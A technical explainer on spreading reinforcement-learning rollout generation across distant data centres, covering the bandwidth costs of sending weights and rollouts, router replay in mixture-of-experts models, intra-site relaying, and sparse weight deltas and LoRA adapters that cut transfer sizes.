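# Reinforcement learning spread across many sites, and what it does to the case for one giant AI cluster

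## Why large training runs were kept at one site, and how reinforcement learning differs

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers called weights. Developers train it by adjusting those weights until its output is good, using thousands of specialised chips at once. For the biggest models, they have mostly put those chips at a single site, and the sites keep growing. In *Inside Prometheus*, Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) credit Meta's Prometheus cluster for the company's Muse models. The cluster is gigawatt-scale, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

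Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which follows, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. Standard pretraining needs all the chips in a run to exchange results many thousands of times. RL spends much of its computing on generating attempts, and the machines that do this need little contact with each other, so a developer can put some of them in distant data centres. Dispersed RL means generating attempts at several distant sites. How far developers can take it affects where they must find electricity, what a giant campus is worth to them, and how easily a government could track the training.

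### How pretraining ties chips together

At each step of pretraining, the software divides a batch of text, often millions of tokens, among many replicas. A replica is one copy of the model, spread over as many chips as it takes to hold and run it. Each replica predicts the tokens in its share of the batch, compares its predictions with the real text, and computes a gradient, which is a list with one number per weight giving the direction and size of the small change that would have improved those predictions. Because a gradient from a small part of the batch is noisy, the replicas average their gradients and all apply the same change, so they start the next step as identical copies. Engineers call this synchronous data parallelism. It is synchronous because no chip can start the next step until all of them have finished and exchanged results.

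Synchronous training is demanding even inside one building. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) point out in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that one chip running 10% slow slows the whole run by 10%, and that a single failure among 100,000 chips can force all of them to restart from the last saved copy of the model. Developers accepted these problems because looser alternatives had trouble producing good models with newer designs. When Patel and colleagues were writing, GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all been trained synchronously.

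The same procedure is impractical over a slow network. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how long it would take, using the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens, for most of the run in batches of 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens each. That is 63 million tokens a batch, and so about 235,000 updates. At every update, each participant has to send a gradient and receive the combined one. With 32 bits per number, that comes to 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits, or about 43 trillion bits. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, so one exchange would take about 8 days and all 235,000 would take about 5,000 years.

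DeepSeek used 2,048 chips in one cluster, on a network that carried 50 gigabytes a second, more than 6,000 times the speed of that home connection. It reported using 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which works out to about 54 days for the whole run and one update roughly every 20 seconds.

The 5,000 years are a worst case because they assume full-size gradients, an exchange at every update and household links. Some methods synchronise far less often, with some loss of quality, and a company can lay its own fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a synchronous pretraining run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by a 4,800 km ring of dedicated cable. Each exchange would take about 220 milliseconds against 5 seconds of computing, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. The 43-millisecond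 round trip between the American coasts is a small delay if the sites exchange data only once every few seconds, though Patel and colleagues thought it would be hard to overcome. The scheme does need a capacity of 6 petabits a second between neighbouring sites, 30 times what a big transatlantic cable carries. It also relies on an extrapolated batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, about 17 times DeepSeek's, to give each site 5 seconds of work between exchanges.

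Large training runs can be split across sites. Google spread the pretraining of Gemini 2.5 over several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. But long links add points of failure and a lot of engineering work, and Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus wherever they can get the power.

### One step of reinforcement learning

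RL has a vocabulary of its own. The model in training, in its current version, is the policy. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, including any use of tools such as a code interpreter. The learner is the group of chips that computes gradients from scored rollouts and updates the weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such run closely enough to follow. DeepSeek started from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 and trained it on problems with checkable answers, in a loop of four parts:

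1. **Generate.** Chips that hold a copy of the policy take a question and produce 16 rollouts for it, each up to 32,768 tokens long (65,536 late in the run).
2. **Score.** A checker assigns each rollout a reward. For a maths problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs the submission against test cases.
3. **Update.** The learner takes 32 questions' worth of scored rollouts, 512 in all, computes gradients and changes the weights.
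4. **Send back.** The new weights go to the generating chips, and the loop starts again.

DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, enough for 16 updates. The run had 10,400 updates, so on these figures the chips generating rollouts needed new weights only about 650 times, compared with 235,000 gradient exchanges in pretraining. During the run, the model's accuracy on AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

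The rule that turns rewards into weight changes is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each rollout with the others on the same question. A rollout's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Say the policy attempts one question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The learner makes the tokens in the two correct rollouts more likely and those in the other six less likely, and a cap in the formula discourages any single update from moving the policy far. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero. The group then adds nothing to the update, as *Bayes-Adaptive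 MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) points out, although its rollouts took as much compute to generate as any others.

An older method, PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the rewards. GRPO replaces that model with simple arithmetic on the rewards within each group, so a rollout's advantage doesn't depend on rollouts for other questions. A machine can therefore take a question, produce the whole group, score it and return the text and a few numbers without contacting the machines working on other questions.

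### Which parts need constant exchange between chips

The learner needs fast links between its chips because they average gradients at every update, just as in pretraining. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) puts the gradients of a fairly modest 32-billion-parameter model at 128 gigabytes. Large models add a second kind of traffic, because one replica does not fit on one chip. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks ("experts") for each token. In pretraining, DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight machines, so tokens had to cross the network many times as they passed through the model. DeepSeek's engineers found that this communication took about as long as the computation, and they had to write special software to run the two at the same time.

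Generation needs fast links too, but only within a replica. The smallest unit on which DeepSeek runs generation for DeepSeek-V3 is 320 chips, which all pass data to one another for every token. Replicas exchange nothing with each other, and each only receives questions and occasional new weights from the rest of the run and sends back finished rollouts. Scoring is even less demanding when a program does it. Running test cases can be slow, but in DeepSeek's system it needed no model in a chip's memory and overlapped with generation.

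Generating text is slow per chip because it is limited more by reading the weights from memory than by calculation. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) estimates that generating 512 rollouts of 32,000 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model would keep one Nvidia H100 busy for about 3.7 hours. Generation therefore uses the most chip time of any part of the reinforcement learning loop, and it is also the easiest part to move to another site.

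In DeepSeek's system, generation and updating took turns, because each module unloaded its model from the chips when it finished, to free memory for the next one. Developers first separated the two jobs to stop expensive chips sitting idle, rather than to spread the work across sites. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and software, surveyed 16 open-source RL libraries and found that they had converged on using one pool of chips to generate all the time and another to train, with a buffer of finished rollouts in between. Once the pools are separate, the generating pool can move to another city and the program's structure stays much the same, though the network between the pools changes. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes a system of this type, with the learner on one well-connected cluster and the generating machines spread across cloud providers and regions, over links of at most 10 gigabits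 a second. A rollout site is a data centre or machine that holds a copy of the policy and generates rollouts away from the learner.

### Distributed and decentralised training

A company that spreads a run over its own data centres is doing something quite different from strangers who pool their machines, even when the software is similar. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) write in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy debates often conflate the two. They call training distributed when it runs across physically distant pools of computing power under one coordinating entity, and decentralised when it runs on computing power that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. They concede that no project has fully operated without a central coordinator. Prime Intellect, the start-up behind the best-known decentralised runs, coordinates them itself. Ownership is easier to test,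 so a run can be called distributed if one owner has many sites and decentralised if there are many owners.

Kryś and colleagues sort pretraining runs by the number of contributing parties and the number of locations. RL runs fit the same grid.

| | One site | Many sites |
|---|---|---|
| **One owner** | *Centralised.* Pretraining: Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3. RL: INTELLECT-3 | *Distributed.* Pretraining: GPT-4.5. RL: the two-data-centre test in *TensorHub* |
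| **Many owners** | No known example | *Decentralised.* Pretraining: INTELLECT-1, Covenant72B. RL: INTELLECT-2 |

*TensorHub* (2026) reports a small test of distributed RL on a 9-billion-parameter model, with 16 learner chips in one data centre and 8 generating chips in another. According to the paper, this set-up mirrors real production, where the spare chips are often in a different building from the learner. Prime Intellect pretrained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines on several continents, and Covenant72B is a larger decentralised pretraining run. INTELLECT-2, an RL run, took its rollouts from more than 800 machines. Prime Intellect then ran INTELLECT-3, a bigger RL run, in a centralised setting.

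Developers can spread RL across many sites, but they don't have to. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0*, published on 4 December 2026, describes RL for a 3-trillion-parameter model at the scale of a 10,000-accelerator cluster.

Other sources use these terms more loosely. Epoch AI applies "decentralized" both to a single company's 23 fibre-linked sites and to volunteers on home connections. Dispersed RL can be either kind, and the difference matters because a company can buy fast links between its sites and trust its own machines, while an open project has to use whatever connections its contributors have and needs some way to check their work.

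## How much data passes between the learner and a remote rollout site

In dispersed RL, the learner sends new weights to every rollout site, and each site sends finished rollouts back. The size of each flow depends on a few properties of the model and the batch. A model with a trillion weights is a convenient example because *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives the necessary details for one with 1.04 trillion weights.

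### Weights going out

The simplest way to update a site is to send it a full snapshot, a complete copy of the policy's weights. If the generating chips use weights rounded to one byte each, a snapshot of a trillion weights is 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. Sending it over a wide-area link (a network connection between distant sites) takes 800 seconds at 10 gigabits a second (Gbps) and 80 seconds at 100 Gbps.

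Real transfers take somewhat longer. In *AReaL-DTE*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed full snapshots of a 30-billion-weight model, 44.5 gigabytes (GB) after compression, sent between clusters through cloud storage. Uploads and downloads took about 20% longer than the link's rated speed implies. With 10 to 20% added, the trillion-weight snapshot would take roughly 15 minutes at 10 Gbps, or 90 seconds at 100 Gbps. At 10 Gbps, a whole update of the 30-billion-weight model took about 315 seconds. About 227 of them went to preparing the snapshot at one end and loading it into the chips at the other, so a faster link alone would have saved little.

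The learner has to send the weights to every site, usually after every update. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes an open-source RL system from the company RadixArk, gives one transfer per training step as the default, though DeepSeek's R1 run sent out weights less often. With ten sites, 10 TB would leave the learner's cluster each time. According to *TensorHub*, production runs typically update their weights every few minutes to every few tens of minutes, so a 15-minute transfer fits between updates only in the slower runs.

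In a run on Miles, RadixArk used 64 chips to train GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion weights, on command-line coding tasks. The median step took 263 seconds. Sending a 744 GB snapshot to each remote site within every step would fully occupy a 23 Gbps link per site. The rollouts sent back would be much smaller. Each step used 64 rollouts of at most 65,536 tokens, which comes to at most about 50 megabytes (MB) at 12 bytes per token.

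Moving the weights within a cluster takes little time. In *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, Hao, Hegde and colleagues describe a test with Kimi K2, whose weights take up 2 TB at two bytes each. The learner's 32 machines sent the weights to four replicas on 16 other machines in 7.5 seconds. Sending a single copy over a 10 Gbps wide-area link would take at least 27 minutes. Even a small model can overload a slow link. In *AuroraRL*, a 16 GB snapshot takes 1.3 seconds to send at 100 Gbps and 128 seconds at 1 Gbps, while generating a batch of rollouts takes only about 45 seconds.

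The newest open models make the problem worse. NVIDIA's *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Weight Refit with the Reshard Collective* (2026) puts Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion weights) at 5.6 TB and Qwen 3.8 (2.4 trillion) at 4.8 TB, at two bytes per weight. Even at one byte per weight, sending Kimi K3 over a 10 Gbps link would take 37 minutes. Many systems therefore send a weight delta, a file holding only the weights that changed, instead of the full snapshot.

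### Rollouts coming back

A rollout is mostly text, which takes little data to send. For each token, the learner needs the token's ID number and the probability that the policy gave it when choosing it. The learner compares that probability with the one its current weights would give, because the limit on how far an update can move the policy depends on the ratio of the two. The ID and the probability take four bytes each, so the learner needs eight bytes per token.

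A batch of 4,096 rollouts with 50,000 tokens each contains 205 million tokens, the same order of magnitude as DeepSeek-R1's batches. At eight bytes per token, the batch is 1.6 GB, about one six-hundredth the size of the full snapshot, and takes 1.3 seconds to send over a 10 Gbps link.

Real systems send a little more. *Mooncake for Miles*, a post from LMSYS, a group that works on software for running models, lists the contents of a rollout captured from a Miles run. Besides token numbers and probabilities, the rollout held about 36 bytes of rewards, lengths and labels, plus a four-byte mask entry for each generated token, marking whether that token should count in training. With the mask, the example batch grows to about 2.5 GB. Tasks with images can add much more, because the learner needs the images too.

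Adding sites increases the total weight traffic but not the total rollout traffic. Eight sites need eight copies of the weights, but each returns only an eighth of the batch. Rollouts finish at different times, so their traffic is spread over the whole step. On a link with the same capacity in both directions, it doesn't take bandwidth from the weights.

### Router replay

The data sent back to the learner stays this small only if the learner can work from the text alone, which it often can't with mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a router scores the experts at each layer for each token and picks the best few. The learner has to run each rollout through the model again to compute gradients, and its router may pick different experts. The generating chips and the learner typically use different software, and often different numerical precision, so their results differ slightly. When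 two experts have almost the same score, that difference is enough to change which one is picked.

*Miles v0.1* gives an example in which experts 2 and 7 process a token during generation, but the learner's router selects 2 and 8. The update then changes expert 8, which had no part in producing the token, instead of expert 7. The learner also computes the wrong probability for the token. Over tens of thousands of tokens per rollout and thousands of updates, such errors can move the policy in the wrong direction, and in the worst case training collapses.

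*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced a remedy called rollout routing replay, or router replay. The generating chips record which experts they used for every token at every layer, and the learner uses the same ones. The learner's router still computes its own scores to weight the chosen experts' outputs, so the router keeps learning. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which covers a smaller mixture-of-experts model, calls router replay the most important change for keeping RL stable on this type of model.

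The record has to travel with the rollout, and it is large. Its size is the product of five numbers:

rollouts × tokens per rollout × expert layers × experts used per token × bytes per index

Kimi K2 routes each token to 8 experts in 60 of its 61 layers, so recording the routing takes 480 indices per token. Each of those layers has 384 experts, more than the 256 that a one-byte index can distinguish. With two bytes per index, the record takes 960 bytes per token, compared with 8 bytes for the token and its probability. Router replay therefore makes the return traffic about 120 times larger, and the example batch grows from 1.6 GB to nearly 200 GB.

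| What crosses the link | Direction | Size | Time at 10 Gbps | Time at 100 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot, one byte per weight | Out, to each site | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| Tokens and probabilities | Back, whole batch | 1.6 GB | 1.3 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| Router record, two bytes per index | Back, whole batch | 197 GB | 2.6 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Router record, four bytes per index | Back, whole batch | 393 GB | 5.2 minutes | 31 seconds |

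*Times assume the link's full rated speed.*

The last row is realistic because some software uses more bytes per index than it needs. Miles uses four, or roughly 60 MB for one 32,000-token rollout on a model shaped like Kimi K2. *EPIC* (2026) describes two versions of routing replay, one with one-byte indices and one with four-byte indices. One byte is enough for DeepSeek-V3, which has exactly 256 experts per layer. Two bytes is a reasonable choice for Kimi K2, and *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026), a study of routing patterns, stores its indices in two bytes each and then compresses them. Packing each of Kimi K2's indices into the nine bits it needs would shrink the record to about 110 GB before compression.

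Not every run sends this data. A model without experts has no expert choices to record, and RadixArk left router replay off in its GLM-5.2 run. *Miles v0.1* suggests that replay may have only a limited effect in asynchronous RL, where generation and weight updates overlap and many other things make the learner's probabilities differ from the recorded ones. Dispersed runs are usually asynchronous, so replay may help them less. The coding company Cursor still used it for its Composer 2 model, whose training was highly asynchronous and used generating chips in both the United States and Europe. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that those chips returned the expert indices for every token at every expert layer.

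Cursor's run also shows how the balance between the flows can reverse. Its weight deltas were a few gigabytes for a trillion-weight model, so with a router record of 100 GB or more, most of the traffic would run towards the learner.

### Relaying within a site

A sizeable rollout site holds many replicas of the model, and each needs the new weights. In Hao and colleagues' test, a replica of Kimi K2 took four machines with eight chips each, so a site with 3,200 such chips would hold 100 replicas. If each replica fetched its own copy from the learner at one byte per parameter, 100 TB would have to cross the wide-area link at every update, which would take more than two hours at 100 Gbps.

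Relaying avoids this. One machine (or, for a large model, the group of machines that makes up one replica) fetches the weights over the wide-area link and passes them to the others over the site's RDMA network, the fast internal network through which chips read each other's memory directly. The wide-area traffic then depends on the number of sites instead of the number of replicas. AuroraRL has one relay per region, which forwards each block of data as it arrives. In a test between Canada and Australia, relaying raised throughput by 4.4% on one set of tasks and 13.9% on another, even though AuroraRL was sending only small weight deltas. Prime Intellect's SHARDCAST software uses a similar method over the public internet.

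TensorHub, a weight-transfer system that ByteDance uses in production, includes relaying in a more general scheme. A central server tracks which replicas hold which version of the weights but stores none itself. When a replica needs the latest version, the server directs it to the least busy copy in its own data centre or, if there is none, to one in another data centre. The first replica to fetch a new version from another data centre is called the seeding replica. While it downloads, the others in its data centre keep generating with their old weights, then copy the new ones from it.

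In ByteDance's two-data-centre test with a 9-billion-weight model, the 8 rollout chips formed four replicas, and each machine had a 200 Gbps connection to the other site. In the baseline, all four replicas fetched the weights from the learner at once, and every rollout chip waited 7.8 seconds per update. With TensorHub, the seeding replica waited 2.5 seconds and the other three took 0.45 seconds each over the local network. The whole training step fell from 68 seconds to 60, so nearly all the saving came from the shorter wait. A further option downloads the weights into ordinary memory while the chips keep working, so the seeding replica stops for only 0.21 seconds to copy them onto its chips.

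The test used a small model on a fast 200 Gbps link. It moved about 20 GB in 2.5 seconds, or 8 GB a second, which is roughly a third of the link's rated speed. At that rate a 1 TB snapshot would take about two minutes, so downloading in the background would matter far more than it did here.

### Why distance costs little

Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so a 10,000 km cable adds 50 milliseconds each way. With detours and equipment on the route, a round trip between continents might take 200 milliseconds. Sending new weights takes a few round trips to announce the version, request it and confirm that it arrived. Five round trips would take one second, which is under 2% of a 60-second step and about 0.4% of a 263-second one, and the rollout chips can keep generating meanwhile.

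Tools add little more. In the GLM-5.2 run, each rollout could use a sandbox, an isolated computer for running commands, for up to 30 turns and up to an hour. If the sandboxes were on another continent, 30 round trips would add 6 seconds.

Splitting a single replica between continents would make generation far slower, because the replica's chips exchange data at every layer for every token. One 200-millisecond round trip at each of Kimi K2's 60 expert layers would add 12 seconds per token, or about a week for a 50,000-token rollout. Dispersed RL avoids this delay by keeping each replica at one site.

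Distance matters indirectly, because it makes a link's capacity harder to use. TCP, the standard protocol for reliable transfers over the internet, sends a limited amount of data before it waits for confirmation, and it slows down when packets go missing. Filling a 10 Gbps link with a 200-millisecond round trip requires 250 MB to be in transit at any moment. Systems commonly split the data over several connections, so that a lost packet holds up only one of them. This cut AuroraRL's time to deliver a 202 MB update between the United States and Canada from 4.7 seconds to 2.9.

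## Sending only the weights that changed

An RL update usually changes only 1 or 2% of the weights as rollout sites store them, so the learner can leave out the rest. *AuroraRL* (earlier called SparrowRL) sent a 202 MB update from the United States to Canada instead of a full 15.6 GB snapshot, and the rollout site ended up with the same weights, bit for bit, as a full download would have produced.

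### Why most stored weights stay the same

The learner keeps a master copy of the policy that uses 32 bits per weight and absorbs every update, however small. For running the model, it rounds the master copy to a format with 16 bits or fewer, and rollout sites get only the rounded copy. The usual 16-bit format, bf16, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the power of two and seven for the digits. Seven bits allow 128 values between one power of two and the next, so neighbouring values are further apart for large numbers than for small ones.

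A weight of 0.01 lies between 1/128 (about 0.0078) and 1/64 (about 0.0156), and dividing that range into 128 steps puts neighbouring values about 0.000061 apart. An update that adds 0.000001 to the master copy changes the rounded weight only if the master copy was already within 0.000001 of the point where it rounds up to the next value. If the master copy is equally likely to be anywhere between two such points, the chance is 0.000001 ÷ 0.000061, or about 1.6%, so the rounded weight stays the same 98.4% of the time. The master copy still keeps the change, so after about 60 updates of this size in the same direction the rounded weight moves by one step.

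The size of an update depends mainly on the learning rate, a number the developer sets. Most developers turn gradients into weight changes with an optimiser called Adam, which divides each weight's average recent gradient by the gradient's typical size. If the gradients keep pointing the same way, the result is close to 1 whether they are large or small, and the weight moves by about the learning rate. A learning rate of 0.000001, which is normal for RL, therefore gives an update of about 0.000001. At ten times that rate, the chance that a weight of 0.01 changes is 0.00001 ÷ 0.000061, or about 16%.

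Measurements fit the 1.6% estimate better than the 16% one. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, which introduces a method called PULSE, covers five models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights, trained for 400 updates at a learning rate of 0.000003. The simple estimate for that rate is 4.9%, but an average of only about 1% of the weights changed per update, and never more than 2%. The estimate is too high because real gradients often change direction, so they partly cancel out in Adam's average. If the same correction held at a learning rate of 0.00001, about 3% of the weights would change, rather than 16%.

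*AuroraRL* reports the sizes of the updates for an 8-billion-weight model trained at a learning rate of 0.000001. Most were smaller than the learning rate, and hardly any were larger. Of the weights that moved in the master copy, 1.27% changed in bf16. This is close to the estimate of 1.6%, partly because two errors offset each other. The updates were smaller than the estimate assumes, but about 5% of the model's weights were below 0.001, where neighbouring bf16 values are at least eight times closer together than at 0.01.

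RL adjusts almost the whole network, since about 99% of the weights in the PULSE tests had a non-zero gradient at each update. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the master and bf16 copies of a 30-billion-weight model. Each update changed more than 99% of the weights in the master copy but only 0.6% of those in the bf16 copy. The result was nearly the same with five varieties of RL, including asynchronous RL and tasks with tool use. In models of up to 671 billion weights, at least 98% of the stored weights stayed the same at every update.

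The changes are scattered over the whole model. Hu and colleagues tracked the expert weights of a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, stored in about 3,000 blocks, through ten consecutive updates, and 98% of the blocks changed every time. Skipping whole experts would save almost nothing, so a system has to look for changes weight by weight. *AuroraRL* suggests that very large mixture-of-experts models should gain even more from deltas, because an update would touch only the experts that the rollouts had used, but Hu and colleagues' measurements suggest otherwise, at least for that model.

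Rollout sites that miss some updates don't need much more data to catch up. In the PULSE tests, versions of the model eight updates apart still shared more than 98% of their weights. Eight separate deltas would each contain about 1% of the weights, so a site that updates only every eighth time needs perhaps a quarter of the traffic, if the learner prepares a single delta covering all eight updates.

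### Building and applying a delta

PULSE and similar systems work roughly as follows.

1. The learner keeps a copy of the rounded weights that it last sent out.
2. After the next update, it rounds the master copy again and compares the two versions bit by bit to find the positions that changed.
3. It lists the changed positions and their new values. The positions are in order, so it can store the gap from each one to the next, which takes less space than the full position.
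4. A general-purpose compression program shrinks the list further.
5. The learner uploads the file to a relay or a storage service, and the rollout sites download it from there.
6. Each site writes the new values over the old ones at the listed positions.
7. The site checks the data against a checksum, a short code computed from the contents, which reveals any damage or missing pieces.
8. Every so often the learner also publishes a full snapshot, so that new machines have somewhere to start.

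If 1% of the weights change, the delta is larger than 1% of the snapshot because it also stores their positions. With four bytes for a position and two for a value, each changed weight takes six bytes, against two bytes per weight in the snapshot. The delta is therefore 3% of the snapshot's size, or about 33 times smaller. Storing the gaps between positions instead takes less space. When one weight in a hundred changes, the average gap is 100, and *AuroraRL* stores any gap below 128 in a single byte. This cut its delta for the 8-billion-weight model from 414 MB to 202 MB. Hu and colleagues estimate that two-byte gaps and compressed values would reduce the size to 3.2 bytes per changed weight. If 0.62% of the weights change, the delta is then about 100 times smaller than the snapshot.

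Comparing the two versions in step 2 means holding a second copy of the model in ordinary memory. Hugging Face tried to avoid this when it added deltas to its open-source RL library, TRL. According to its *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026), its engineers used Adam's running averages to predict which weights would change, but they caught only about 30% of them and went back to comparing every weight. Their method tested whether each update was large compared with the spacing of bf16 values. This misses weights already close to a rounding point, which a tiny update can change, and that probably explains much of the failure.

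Step 6 replaces the old values instead of adding differences to them, because addition can introduce a rounding error that stays in a site's copy until something overwrites that weight. Usually there is no error, since the format can hold the difference between two close values exactly. Weights near zero are the exception. Suppose the format kept three significant digits and an update took a weight from 1.00 millionth to 0.00123 millionths. The difference, −0.99877 millionths, would round to −0.999, and adding it would leave 0.001 instead of 0.00123. Replacing values also makes retries harmless, whereas adding the same difference twice would give the wrong weight.

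*AuroraRL* adds differences anyway, and its developers describe the result as exact. To prevent mistakes with retries, they label each delta with the version it applies to, and a site accepts the delta only if it holds that version. A site that falls behind downloads the deltas it missed and applies them in order. For the 8-billion-weight model, each missed update adds 202 MB to the download, so a site can miss dozens of updates before a new snapshot becomes the smaller download.

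The periodic snapshots can account for most of the remaining traffic. Fireworks AI, which hosts models and supported Cursor's Composer 2 run, reports deltas averaging 20.3 GiB for a model with a 1,024 GiB snapshot, or 1.98% of its size (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). Using a delta for every update would have cut traffic by 98%, but over 50 updates it fell by about 94%. Two snapshots in that period would explain the difference. Two snapshots and 48 deltas come to 3,022 GiB, about two-thirds of it from the snapshots, while 50 snapshots would come to 51,200 GiB. TRL sends a full snapshot every tenth time by default, which limits the saving to 90%. *AuroraRL* avoids most of this traffic by keeping its snapshots in storage, so that only machines that need one download it.

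### What deltas achieved in tests

| | Weights in the model | Full snapshot | Delta | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 0.6 billion | 1.2 GB | 20–35 MB | 34–60 times |
| PULSE | 7 billion | 14 GB | 108 MB | 130 times |
| *AuroraRL* | 8 billion | 15.6 GB | 202 MB | 79 times |
| Hu and colleagues (projected, uncompressed) | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 31 GB | 43 times |
| Fireworks AI | about a trillion | 1,024 GiB | 20.3 GiB | 50 times |

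*AuroraRL* has the most detailed test of whole training runs, using a link between the United States and Canada that varied between 0.5 and 1 Gbps. The developers trained models of 4, 8 and 14 billion weights on maths problems and measured throughput, the number of tokens the whole system processed per second. For comparison, they ran Prime Intellect's RL software, which sent full weights after every update. With deltas, throughput was 2.4 to 3.7 times higher for the smallest model and 7.7 to 9.5 times higher for the largest. Five updates of the 8-billion-weight model took 5 minutes 9 seconds with deltas and 15 minutes 48 seconds with full weights. After 800 updates, the 4-billion-weight model solved 90.6% of 500 maths problems when trained with deltas, compared with 90.4% when trained with full weights.

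The throughput gain from sending deltas depends on how slow the link is. At 10 Gbps, sending the full 8-billion-weight model took 17 seconds, while generating each batch took about 45 seconds, so a system that transfers weights in the background would lose little by sending all of them. A full trillion-weight model takes over a minute to send even at 100 Gbps, so deltas stay useful on much faster links for a model that size.

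The throughput gap between full weights and deltas grows with more regions. With the rollout chips in a single region, the system that sent full weights processed 7,137 tokens a second. When the developers spread the same number of chips over Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland, its throughput fell by 83%, to 1,219, while throughput with deltas fell by 14%.

*AuroraRL* also estimates that its throughput is within 1.3 to 8.9% of what a single cluster with an RDMA network would reach. This is weaker evidence, because the developers never ran the job on such a cluster. They calculated the figure by replacing the long-distance transfer times in their own runs' timing records with those of a fast internal network.

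The PULSE method has run over the public internet, with two 7-billion-weight models and rollout machines spread around the world. Its deltas averaged 108 MB, and every transfer passed its checksum. For a model of this size with 50 seconds of work between updates, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* estimates that a 0.2 Gbps link is enough to keep the chips busy 90% of the time, compared with 20 Gbps for sending full snapshots.

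Hu and colleagues trained a larger model, with 106 billion weights, on 128 chips, half of which generated rollouts. With the cluster's RDMA network switched off, sending the full weights took 45.6 seconds and sending a delta took 2.3. The chips were all in one cluster, so the test shows the effect of a smaller file but not of distance. For a model with 671 billion weights, they projected that a delta would take 10.5 seconds and the full weights almost five minutes. In a separate run with the 30-billion-weight model, they applied both the delta and the full weights at every update, and the resulting weights were identical, bit for bit.

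Moving the file is only part of the time an update takes. A 20.3 GiB delta needs about 17 seconds on a 10 Gbps link, but Fireworks AI says getting a new version to rollout clusters around the world takes a few minutes, including the work at both ends. Most of this happens in the background, and the chips stop for less than a minute to swap the weights. In one update that Hugging Face logged, the whole process took 9.4 seconds and generation stopped for 1.1 seconds.

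Both companies send their deltas through ordinary cloud storage. The learner uploads each file once, and any number of sites can fetch it without a direct connection to the learner. Hugging Face tried this with the learner, the rollout server and the task environment (the word game Wordle) on three machines that shared no private network.

### Training a small adapter instead

Developers can also freeze the large model and train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin trainable blocks to each large frozen block. A block with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million weights, while its two thin blocks at rank 16 hold about 131,000 in total (4,096 × 16 plus 16 × 4,096). Rollout sites download the frozen model once, and after that they need only the updated adapter.

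In bf16, that adapter takes 0.26 MB and the full block takes 34 MB. If 0.62% of the block's weights changed and each took 3.2 bytes to send, a delta for the block would be about 0.33 MB, so the adapter saves hardly more than the delta does. A rank-64 adapter would be three times as large as the delta. Nearly all of an adapter's weights change at every update, so deltas don't help with adapters, and Hu and colleagues send them whole.

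An adapter's main advantage is that each version contains all the changes to the frozen model. A site can miss any number of updates and then fetch the latest one, and a new machine needs just the frozen model and one small file. The learner doesn't have to compare versions or publish more snapshots of the full model. But a low-rank adapter can change the model only in limited ways.

Adapters can still learn a lot from RL. In November 2026 Hugging Face released three adapters for Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, each trained for a different agent harness (a program that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step). According to らぼまる's *Hugging Face、Qwen3.8-27Bハーネス別LoRAアダプター公開* (2026), one adapter raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, from 39% to 55% and cut the average tokens per task from 2,900 to 1,500. These figures compare the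 adapter with the original model, so they don't show how much more Hugging Face would have gained by training all the weights.

### When deltas stop helping

Deltas are small only when the learning rate is low. If 16% of the weights changed, as in the simple estimate for a rate of 0.00001, a delta with three bytes per changed weight would still be about a quarter the size of a bf16 snapshot. If two-thirds changed, it would be as large as the snapshot. Pretraining uses learning rates of around 0.0001, which is more than the gap between neighbouring bf16 values near 0.01, so most of the weights would change at every update.

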